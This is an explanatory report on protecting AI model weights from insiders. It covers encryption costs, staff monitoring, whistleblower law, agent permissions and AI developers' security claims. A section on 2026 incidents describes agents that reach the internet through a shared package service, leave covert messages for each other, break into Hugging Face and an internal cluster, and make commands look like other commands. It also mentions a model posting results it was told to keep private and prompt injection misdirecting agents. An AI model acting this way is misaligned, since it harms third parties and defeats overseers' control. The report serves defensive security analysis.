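The measured slowdown was 0.91 per cent for a model of 125 million parameters and 0.028 per cent for one of 8 billion. But these are small models, and the chip's 32 GB of memory cannot hold one of 70 billion. A leading developer spreads its models over many chips, which then need encrypted links between them. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use, and their design still requires trust in whoever makes the chip and its firmware. Most of the named authors worked at Huawei's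 research centre in Zurich.

RAND's 2024 report proposed going further, with hardware that would hold the weights and answer questions using the model, but have no command for exporting the weights. This is usually called a secure weight module, and it would protect the weights much as a hardware security module protects a key. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked its development eighth in importance among possible AI security projects. They describe it as still to be designed and built.

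Scale is the obvious difficulty. A security module guards a few thousand bytes, whereas the weights of a 1 TB model alone would fill the memory of six Blackwell GPUs. The sealed unit would have to be at least a whole server, with its cooling and power supply. Engineers could not open it to replace a failed chip without triggering the erasure. The fixed interface would also suit a finished model much better than one that researchers are still training or analysing internally.

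### What the protection costs

Recent measurements disagree widely, and most of the difference seems to come from hardware and software settings.

| Test | Setting | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two models | 15.0% and 17.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell, tuned software | About 1–3% less output |
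| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight Blackwell GPUs | About 10–13% more time |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports losses in output of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but it divides the drop by the slower speed. Measured against the faster speed, the smaller model's output fell by 15.0 per cent, from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer. To maintain its output, a service that needs 10,000 GPUs would need about 2,100 more if the loss were 17.5 per cent, and about 300 more if it were 3 per cent.

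Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. The delays come from encrypting the data that passes between the CPU and the GPUs and between one GPU and another. Each instruction the CPU sends takes at least 12 microseconds longer, so software that bundles hundreds of instructions into one avoids most of this delay. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they publish the unfavourable results too. They measured only speed and assumed that confidential mode is secure.

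Training is harder to protect without a large slowdown, because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data. At the 10 to 13 per cent slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured, a 90-day run would take roughly nine to twelve days longer, and one test with 8-bit numbers took 24 per cent longer. Those tests used a single server. The largest models train on thousands of servers, and confidential mode currently blocks the direct transfers between network equipment and GPU memory that such clusters rely on. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of losing those transfers, so their 10 to 13 per cent is a poor guide to how much a leading developer's training would slow.

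Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's detailed timing and profiling tools, since they could reveal protected data. Engineers would have to diagnose a slowdown in a training run without them.

### What developers have deployed

The best-known deployments protect users' data rather than the developer's weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests from iPhones on Apple's own chips and is designed so that Apple's staff cannot read them. Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp in 2025, built on confidential virtual machines and GPUs. The same technology could protect weights from administrators, but a system that stops a company from reading its customers' messages doesn't necessarily stop its engineers from copying the model.

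For weights, public statements mostly describe plans. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) called for GPUs that could prove their identity, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip, and presented this as something the industry still had to develop. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a guide to the design and risks of systems that could protect both weights and users' data in this way. It does not report that Anthropic's main models already run on such a system.

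## Monitoring of staff and systems

Encryption and attestation control which software receives the key to a model's weights, but they don't show why an authorized engineer started that software. Companies monitor staff and systems to detect when people misuse access they were properly granted.

Monitoring alerts someone to an action but leaves it possible, whereas withholding a permission prevents it. Monitoring may also deter people who know about it and expect to be caught. To protect model weights, it works best alongside a cap on outgoing data, which slows copying so that an alarm can arrive before the copying is finished. Deterrence does little against people who expect to be abroad before anyone acts, as former Twitter employee Ali Alzabarah was.

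### What a company can record

Logs are most useful for monitoring access to the weights. If the weights are in a central store, the system can record the account, checkpoint, operation, destination and amount of data for each access, along with the approval that permitted it. A program can compare every entry with the list of approved requests and raise an alarm if an entry has no match. This check doesn't require a definition of normal behaviour. In the earlier example of 20 requests a week, one person could read every entry. Knowledge is much harder to log, and RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model's architecture memorised.

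Staff open code and documents too often for anyone to approve each access, so companies compare activity with a baseline, a record of what each account usually does. This will expose an engineer who normally opens 40 documents a day and suddenly opens 400, but not a thief who takes files slowly. Linwei Ding allegedly uploaded files from Google at a rate that averaged only about four per working day.

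Data-loss prevention software examines files as they leave a laptop or the network. It can block a file because of its destination or because its contents match a known secret document. Compressing a file, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did, can keep the software from recognizing the contents. A rule about destinations is harder to evade, since compression doesn't change where the file is sent, but it doesn't stop someone from photographing the screen.

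Decoy files are fakes that nobody has a reason to open, such as a folder named after a non-existent model. Almost any use of one is suspicious, so decoys cause few false alarms. If 50 of the 1,000 folders in a document store are decoys, an intruder who opens 20 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of opening at least one decoy. But an employee who steals their own team's work knows which folders are real and may never open a decoy.

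### How employers have discovered insiders

The best-known case studies come from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (2004), Marisa Reddy Randazzo and colleagues examined 23 incidents. People with no responsibility for security, mostly customers and supervisors, detected 61 per cent of them. System logs helped to identify the culprit in 74 per cent of cases, so the logs were often more useful for identifying culprits than for detecting incidents.

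This is discouraging for AI developers. A developer whose model is copied still has the original, so nobody notices a loss and complains, as a bank's customers do when money disappears.

Colleagues may notice warning signs before an insider commits sabotage. In *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), Michelle Keeney and colleagues studied 49 cases and found that 80 per cent of the insiders had behaved in a worrying way at work beforehand. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many harmless employees behave the same way. It also covers only insiders who were caught.

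Departures are a more specific warning sign. CERT's Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano reported in 2011 that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. A company can therefore review an employee's recent activity as soon as they resign, without watching everyone equally closely. The allegations against Li fit this pattern, but Ding's copying began long before he left Google.

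### The daily burden of false alarms

Software that monitors all staff has the same base-rate problem as vetting, but the problem recurs every day. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest employees each day, an AI company with 3,000 staff gets 30 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would occupy two analysts full time.

| False alarms per person per day | Alarms a day among 3,000 staff | Honest staff flagged at least once in 250 working days |
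|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 2.5% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are distributed randomly among staff. In practice, they would probably flag the same people repeatedly, those with unusual jobs or hours.

The false-alarm problem is worse for systems that assess single events. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Facade* that a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts, and they warn that analysts would quickly start to ignore them.

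### Tests on invented data

Companies rarely share their internal logs, so many researchers test detection software on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Its employees and their activity are synthetic, unlike those in the CERT case studies. *ADSAGE* (2020) reviews earlier results on this data. The best pair of detection and false-alarm rates it cites came from a method that caught 86 per cent of threats but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless samples. Another method scored nearly perfectly on a different measure, but it relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit.

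Newer methods raise fewer false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms from 79.72 to 6.32 a day on a version of the data with about 1,000 simulated employees. At that rate, 3,000 staff would still produce about 19 a day. A stricter baseline method raised only 0.42 a day but caught almost nobody. The study wrongly describes the data as coming from a real company.

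In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much realism matters. Five experts rated samples of the CERT data 1.78 out of 5 for realism, and many of its emails are meaningless strings of words. The same experts gave 4.20 to data that Yu and colleagues had created by having AI agents play the staff of 20-person organisations.

Four detectors that Yu and colleagues trained and tested on CERT scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the F1 measure, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. When the detectors trained on CERT and then faced the new data, their scores fell to about 0.46. Three of the four had flagged every record. Attacks made up 30 per cent of the test, so flagging everything gives a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and a score of

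2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46.

A detector can therefore be useless even if its score looks respectable. The preprint's abstract also gives an average of 0.99 on CERT, which does not match the preprint's table. The peer-reviewed version, by Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), omits that figure from its abstract but still reports a substantial drop in performance on unfamiliar data.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the CERT data contains no chat threads, task tickets or descriptions of code changes. Staff at AI developers discuss much of their research in those places.

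### A test inside Google

The most informative published test used the real logs of a company with over 100,000 employees. Google has run a detection system called Facade since 2018, and Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Facade*, explain how it works:

1. Facade describes the employee by job type, length of service and closest colleagues, whom it identifies from shared meetings, code reviews and managers.
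2. It describes each document, database or internal website by who has opened it before.
3. It learns from a year of ordinary logs which employees and resources go together. For examples of abnormal access, it pairs one employee with a resource that someone else opened.
4. It discards an odd access if several people in similar jobs did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a work reason.
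5. It adds up each person's remaining oddities over seven days, counting repetitions of the same behaviour only once, and ranks everyone for the analysts.

In theory, step 3 amounts to ranking accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(resource | employee's situation) / P(resource).

Lift is a document's share of a group's accesses divided by its share of all accesses at the company, so a document is not suspicious merely because few people open it. Suppose a chip design accounts for one in 100,000 of all accesses. If it accounts for one in 1,000 accesses by chip engineers, the lift is 100, and their accesses look normal. If it accounts for one in 10 million accesses by advertising staff, the lift is 0.01, and an access by one of them looks suspicious.

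For the test, fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their own work. One of the four scenarios was AI research, including source code and model weights. The volunteers used their normal access and took nothing out of the company. With a budget of ten audits a day, Facade would have led analysts to three or four of the fifteen.

Ten audits a day is a small burden for a company of that size, and much of the published work falls far short of that. But Facade missed at least eleven of the volunteers, who were doing what it is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker whenever they audited one. They report that Facade uncovered several real malicious events in its first weeks, but give no details that outsiders could check.

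According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Facade's main weakness is that it cannot detect theft that looks like ordinary work, so it is unsuitable for catching an employee who takes files relevant to their own job. Google uses other defences against such theft. Ding's copying, which took place while Facade was in use, was at least partly of this kind. The weakness matters at an AI developer because the people best placed to steal a training recipe are those who work on it.

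### The insider-threat team

Monitoring software records only part of the evidence. A personnel manager may know that an engineer has resigned or is in a bitter dispute, while the security team knows that the same engineer has just copied an unusual number of files. Each fact may have an innocent explanation, and each department may decide that what it knows is not worth reporting.

NIST's control PM-12, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the draft SL5 standard, calls for an insider-threat programme with a team from several disciplines. NIST stresses personnel records because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. It recommends using these signs to focus monitoring on fewer people. Since personnel records are private, NIST also wants lawyers involved to keep the monitoring lawful.

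A 2011 presidential order, issued after Chelsea Manning's leak, requires US organisations that handle classified information to have an insider-threat programme. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, matches the government's various insider-threat rules to individual controls in an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue. A private AI developer without classified work can choose whether to follow them.

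The draft SL5 standard would have the team coordinate information security, personnel security, legal staff, human resources and physical security. Thiergart and colleagues would also vary monitoring by position. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 would get periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while the company would intensively monitor everything SenL-5 custodians do in restricted systems. The company could suspend someone's access as soon as warning signs appeared.

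Suspending access is reasonable when the alternative is losing the weights, but most people under suspicion will be innocent. A suspension should therefore be quick to reverse and should not count as discipline. Otherwise managers will hesitate to report a colleague who may only be having a bad month.

### Who watches the administrators

Administrators can often switch off monitoring or edit its records. Edward Snowden was a systems administrator working for a contractor when he copied secret files from the US National Security Agency. In December 2013, officials told The New York Times that investigators might never learn everything he took, partly because the Hawaii site where he worked lacked up-to-date monitoring software.

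The usual remedy is an append-only log, to which a system can add entries but in which nobody can change or delete old ones. A separate team has to hold it:

1. Each server immediately sends its entries to a collector run by that team. The server's administrators have no account on the collector.
2. The collector numbers each entry and computes a fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing one old entry would therefore change every later fingerprint.
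3. Every hour, the collector sends its latest fingerprint to somebody outside the team, such as an auditor.

The last step is needed because whoever runs the collector could rewrite an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. The auditor's copy would reveal the change.

An administrator can stop a server from sending log entries, or make it send false ones. The system that collects the logs can raise an alarm when an entry's sequence number is missing or a server stops sending entries. False entries are harder to spot, so the company needs a second record from equipment that the administrator doesn't control. If the server's log shows a 2 GB transfer but the network hardware counted 900 GB, someone should investigate.

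Someone also has to read the logs. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case database for his name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system could record such searches, but the FBI did not routinely review the records. Someone outside the monitoring team should review a log of the team's own searches, because its tools would show a spy exactly which colleagues are under suspicion.

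### Privacy and labour law

Monitoring reveals a lot about honest people. American law generally lets employers monitor their own systems, especially when employees consent. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies the right to see much of the personal information their employer holds about them. Federal labour law prohibits employers from spying on union organising.

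European law is stricter, which matters for developers with offices in London, Paris or Zurich. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It ruled this way because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he had received advance notice and whether less intrusive monitoring would have been enough.

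Detection does not always require reading what people write. Facade uses only records of who opened what, not the contents of documents. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Google also excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing, explains the method to its staff, and checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among those it flags. These limits are sensible and probably make detection only slightly worse, since the strongest signal is an unusual combination of person and resource.

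Such records can still be revealing. An employee organising a union suddenly contacts colleagues in departments they have never worked with. A safety researcher who suspects another team of hiding a bad test result reads files outside their own area. Software that searches for unusual access could flag both as possible spies.

### Whether monitoring creates insiders

Some evidence suggests that monitoring makes people behave worse. Chase Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency* (2021), surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to break workplace rules. This could be because employers monitor troublesome workplaces, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, in which those who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat on a task. They felt less responsible for their own conduct, though fair treatment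 reduced the effect.

By contrast, *Cleaning House* (2015), a field study by Lamar Pierce and colleagues, found that after 392 American restaurants installed software to detect theft by staff, detected theft fell by 22 per cent and revenue rose.

Neither study examined anything close to espionage at an AI developer. Restaurant theft is small and repeated, so staff have time to learn that the software works, whereas someone who steals a model needs to succeed only once. The experiments still suggest that a company should explain what it monitors and apply the same rules to managers. Closely monitoring the few accounts that can reach the weights also seems less likely to cause resentment than recording every employee's keystrokes.

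### Leaving room to report dangers

Tools that catch a spy sending documents to a rival will also catch an employee sending evidence of danger to a regulator. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had given board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, and employees who watch such a dispute may keep quiet. In its exit agreements, OpenAI also threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat in May 2024, after Vox reported it.

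Several laws now give some protection:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, or breaches of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company |
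| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected breaches of law, to government or certain people inside the company |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Employees and contractors | Trade secrets disclosed in confidence to an official or lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, through internal or official channels |

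SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates. The law's main weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee, which may exclude an infrastructure engineer who comes across a dangerous test result. The other laws depend on a suspected breach, but a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. None of the four laws gives general permission to take documents to a newspaper, though the EU directive allows public disclosure in limited circumstances.

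A developer can strictly protect its model weights and still allow open reporting, because a person can describe a danger in a few pages without including any weights. Its security policy can name the authorities and lawyers staff may always speak to, and exempt those reports from its disclosure rules. The company and a regulator can also agree in advance on a secure way to deliver material that would itself be dangerous.

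Monitoring makes it harder for staff to report concerns anonymously. If only five people opened a document, the company can use the access log to narrow its search for the source to those five. Hidden markers in each copy could identify the person who gave it to a regulator. An outside body should therefore run the reporting channel, and staff should be able to reach it from a personal device. The insider-threat team should not be authorized to search its logs for the source of a protected report, and the people who review the team's searches should check that it hasn't done so.

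## AI agents as insiders

AI developers now authorise software, as well as people, to access their systems. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, a code repository or a web browser, to work through a task with little supervision. An agent that edits training code or runs experiments is an insider, because the term covers anything with authorised access.

Agents already do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that engineers now mostly direct and review, and that Anthropic accepts that counting lines almost certainly overstates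 the productivity gain. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned AI as a distinct form of insider threat. They mean models that pursue something their developers did not intend, and that might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company. The draft sets no measures specifically against this threat. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against hostile states cover much of the same ground, and they expect later versions to address the problem more directly. They are right about the cap on outgoing data, which works the same way whether a person or a model is doing the copying, but interviews, references and reports of foreign contacts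 don't help assess a model.

### How an agent differs from an employee

A developer can run 1,000 copies of one agent, all with the same weaknesses. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling for a certain trick. If they decide independently, an average of one will fall for it, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million. If 1,000 copies of a model read the same text and always respond alike, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them fall for it. Real copies vary somewhat, so the risk of a mass failure lies between these extremes.

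Agents also act faster than people can respond. A security team that takes a day to review an alarm may be quick enough for an employee who copies four files a day, but an agent could read thousands of files in that time.

An AI agent cannot go to prison or lose a career, so the law does not deter it. A developer has to rely on training instead, and training can encourage the wrong behaviour. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded one of its research models for probing off-limits parts of its environment, and that this probing became more common as training went on. But a developer can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and shut it down without going through a disciplinary process.

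The last difference is that text an agent reads can misdirect it. A model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a web page or code comment as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, turns the agent into a confused deputy, which uses its own permissions on an attacker's behalf. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the attack can spread, because one model's compromised output becomes another model's input.

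### Identity and permissions

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the login of the employee who started it. The agent can then read and change everything the employee can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them did what.

A safer design gives each running agent an identity of its own and a credential that expires when the task ends. Its permissions are the overlap of three sets:

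*A* = *E* ∩ *T* ∩ *L*,

where *E* is what the employee may do, *T* is what the task needs and *L* is what the company lets any agent do. If the employee can open 40,000 files, the task needs 30 of them and company rules keep agents away from two of those, the agent can open 28. An agent that starts other agents can pass on only permissions that it holds itself.

The company also sets permissions tool by tool. An agent that fixes failing tests needs to read one repository and run the tests, but not to send email or install software. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance among possible AI security projects. One of the researchers co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents, though the ranking came from the experts' scores.

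Each agent needs a named employee who is responsible for its permissions and can stop it. Someone who runs hundreds of agents cannot watch them all, but an alarm at night has to reach a person with the authority to act on it.

An agent's commands should run in a confined environment outside the weight enclave. The model can run inside the enclave and send its commands as short pieces of text to another machine, which runs them, so the agent never needs permission to read its own weights.

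Liu and colleagues propose checking every data request, tool use and message between models, though they write about networks of small devices rather than AI companies. They would also give each request to the least capable model that can handle it. A weaker model is less able to escape confinement, but it may be easier to deceive. They also propose formally verifying all inputs and outputs, which is too ambitious because nobody can prove that a paragraph of English is harmless. It is much easier to check whether an agent is allowed to send a particular file to a particular address.

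### An agent asks for a file its task does not need

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a fine-tuned model does badly on a coding test. She also belongs to the compartment that holds the training recipe for the company's next model.

1. She opens a task that covers the test code, the test results and the fine-tuning data. The system creates an identity for the agent, records her as the responsible employee and issues a credential for four hours.
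2. One of the results files mentions the recipe, and the agent asks to open it.
3. The gateway refers the request to the policy engine. The researcher may read the recipe, but it is not on the task's list, so the engine refuses. If the agent had been using her login, it would have got the file.
4. The agent continues without the recipe. If it cannot, it sends her a request that names the exact file and gives a reason.
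5. She can approve that one file for that one task. For a recipe this sensitive, the company might also require approval from the compartment's owner.

The refusal protects the recipe whatever the agent's reason for asking, so the engine does not have to work out that reason. The recipe may have been useful, the agent may have been searching too widely, or an intruder may have planted the reference in the results file.

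If the researcher approves, the recipe becomes part of the text the agent works from, and details may appear in anything it writes afterwards. The company should therefore restrict access to the agent's report as strictly as access to the recipe, and start the next task in a fresh session.

The main weakness, as with any approver, is that she may get too many requests to consider each one properly. If she runs 20 agents and each makes three extra requests an hour, she has to decide on one every minute. Agents should therefore keep working after a refusal whenever they can, and the company should correct task lists that repeatedly cause requests.

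### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had exceeded their permissions. In one, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

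The second case was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Because they still needed to install software packages, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service that could itself reach the internet. Many of the agents shared one credential for this service.

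The agents used this service to leave messages for each other, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using credentials that users had left exposed online. They downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

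Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

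Some of the test problems were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

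METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosing it. The team did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster.

Zero trust explains part of what went wrong. OpenAI guarded the sandbox but trusted a shared service inside the boundary that had wider access than the agents using it. The shared credential also made it hard to treat each agent separately. But separate identities would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, and within days the agents had built a new message board, for which, according to METR, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

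OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings, which the technical report sets out:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance |
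| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

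The monitoring worked at least twice before the attack, but nobody drew the right conclusion from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This reversal is sensible because a needless pause wastes some computing time, whereas a late one can let a problem spread among agents. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message.

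OpenAI also removed the package service from this research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. That code is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and further controls are meant to stop it from changing its own network limits.

OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation with this behaviour in mind.

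Agents may also try to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, in which an agent made one command look like another. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. A company should still send logs of an agent's actions to equipment that the agent cannot reach, as it would for an administrator.

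In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't replace a boundary. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and even one could have found a way out and told the others.

### Whether one AI may approve another's work

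Anthropic's figures show why developers want AI reviewers. If an engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 now merges 800, a colleague who reads every line at 200 lines an hour needs four hours a day instead of half an hour. Most companies would rather have a model do much of that reading.

A model can be a useful reviewer. OpenAI's coding tool has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and blocks risky ones or asks the user. The mode was not running during the July tests. When OpenAI later applied it to a sample of the agents' actions, it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run.

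Two copies of one model should not count as two parties. Suppose an agent writes a harmful change once in every 10,000 changes, and a reviewer misses 5 per cent of harmful changes. With an independent reviewer, one change in 200,000 is harmful and gets through. If half of the harmful changes come from a flaw that the author and reviewer share, and the reviewer always misses those, the figure rises to about one in 19,000. An outsider may also mislead both copies with a single instruction hidden in the code.

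The July incident suggests that agents from one developer are poor checks on each other. OpenAI reported that one agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Using a different model from the same developer would not have solved the problem, since agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in.

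Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model can therefore disagree, especially if the reviewer has a separate task and never sees the author's arguments. A model from another company would be more independent, though models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. A developer would also have to run that model on its own servers to avoid showing its code to a competitor.

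The most workable rule is to let AI reviewers reject any change but approve only those that a company could easily reverse. Changes to access rules, monitoring, build systems or anything that handles the weights would still need approval from two people, neither of whom used an agent to write the change. Each approval also has to be a signed record from the approval system, so that no agent can create one by posting a message.

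### When a person misuses an internal AI tool

A human insider can also use an AI tool to search for secrets, as Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly did at OpenAI. A person reading 40 documents a day would need 250 working days to read 10,000, but an AI tool can search them all in one session and summarise the interesting ones.

Even if the tool searches only documents the user is allowed to read, a summary can reveal something that no single document does. A list of chip orders, a travel calendar and a test schedule might together show when the next model will start training. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting how many compartments a single answer may draw on.

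For each answer the tool gives, the company should log who asked and which documents the tool used. If the tool opens every document under its own account and the logs don't identify the user, software that looks for unusual combinations of employee and document won't detect them. Recording the questions as well would help investigators, but it would also reveal which employees had been asking about a safety problem, so the insider-threat team should need a second person's approval to read the questions.

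Transformer describes a worse possibility, in which an insider turns a capable model against the company or the public. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of released models. An employee could ask such a model to plan a cyberattack or to help smuggle out its own weights. A developer can protect these versions much as it protects the weights, by limiting access to a few people, ending that access after each test and requiring a second person's approval before anyone connects one to the internet.

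## What developers claim, and who checks

Even when a developer's security doesn't depend on trusting any one employee, outsiders still have to trust the developer. They would bear much of the harm if someone stole its model weights, but they learn about its defences mainly from documents the company writes itself. Most of these documents state intentions and some report measures already in place, but independent testers have publicly confirmed very little.

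### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published unusually detailed information about its security, which makes its promises easier to fault. It groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, before establishing whether the model needed it. It counted more than 100 security controls, but that number means little by itself because one control can be a single firewall rule or a whole approval system.

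The standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with known methods. It does not cover attacks by about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, or by state programmes that single out Anthropic.

In a footnote, Anthropic limited its promise of robust controls against employees to "basic" insiders, meaning those with neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can ask for it, and anyone working for a state.

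These names are misleading because they describe access, not skill. A junior engineer who is allowed to request an hour on a server that runs Claude counts as a sophisticated insider, while a salesperson with experience in theft counts as a basic one. The standard therefore left out the employees who could most easily take the weights and covered only those with less access. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without this exception, so it is not equivalent to ASL-3 despite the similar name.

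Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That reasoning makes sense for a state with its own weapons scientists, but not for an engineer who sells the weights to a group that has none, and the footnote gives no separate reason for leaving out the engineer.

The exclusion took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard. Narrowing a promise just before it applies looks bad, although the narrower promise is more useful if the company keeps it and could not have kept the broader one.

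Under this policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard and then informed the board. The policy also called for plans to have outsiders validate the risk assessment, audit a sample of the controls and stage attacks, but the findings were to go to management, with no duty to publish them.

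### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host Claude, as Amazon's and Google's already did. The same day, a critic published an argument that Anthropic was breaking its own policy:

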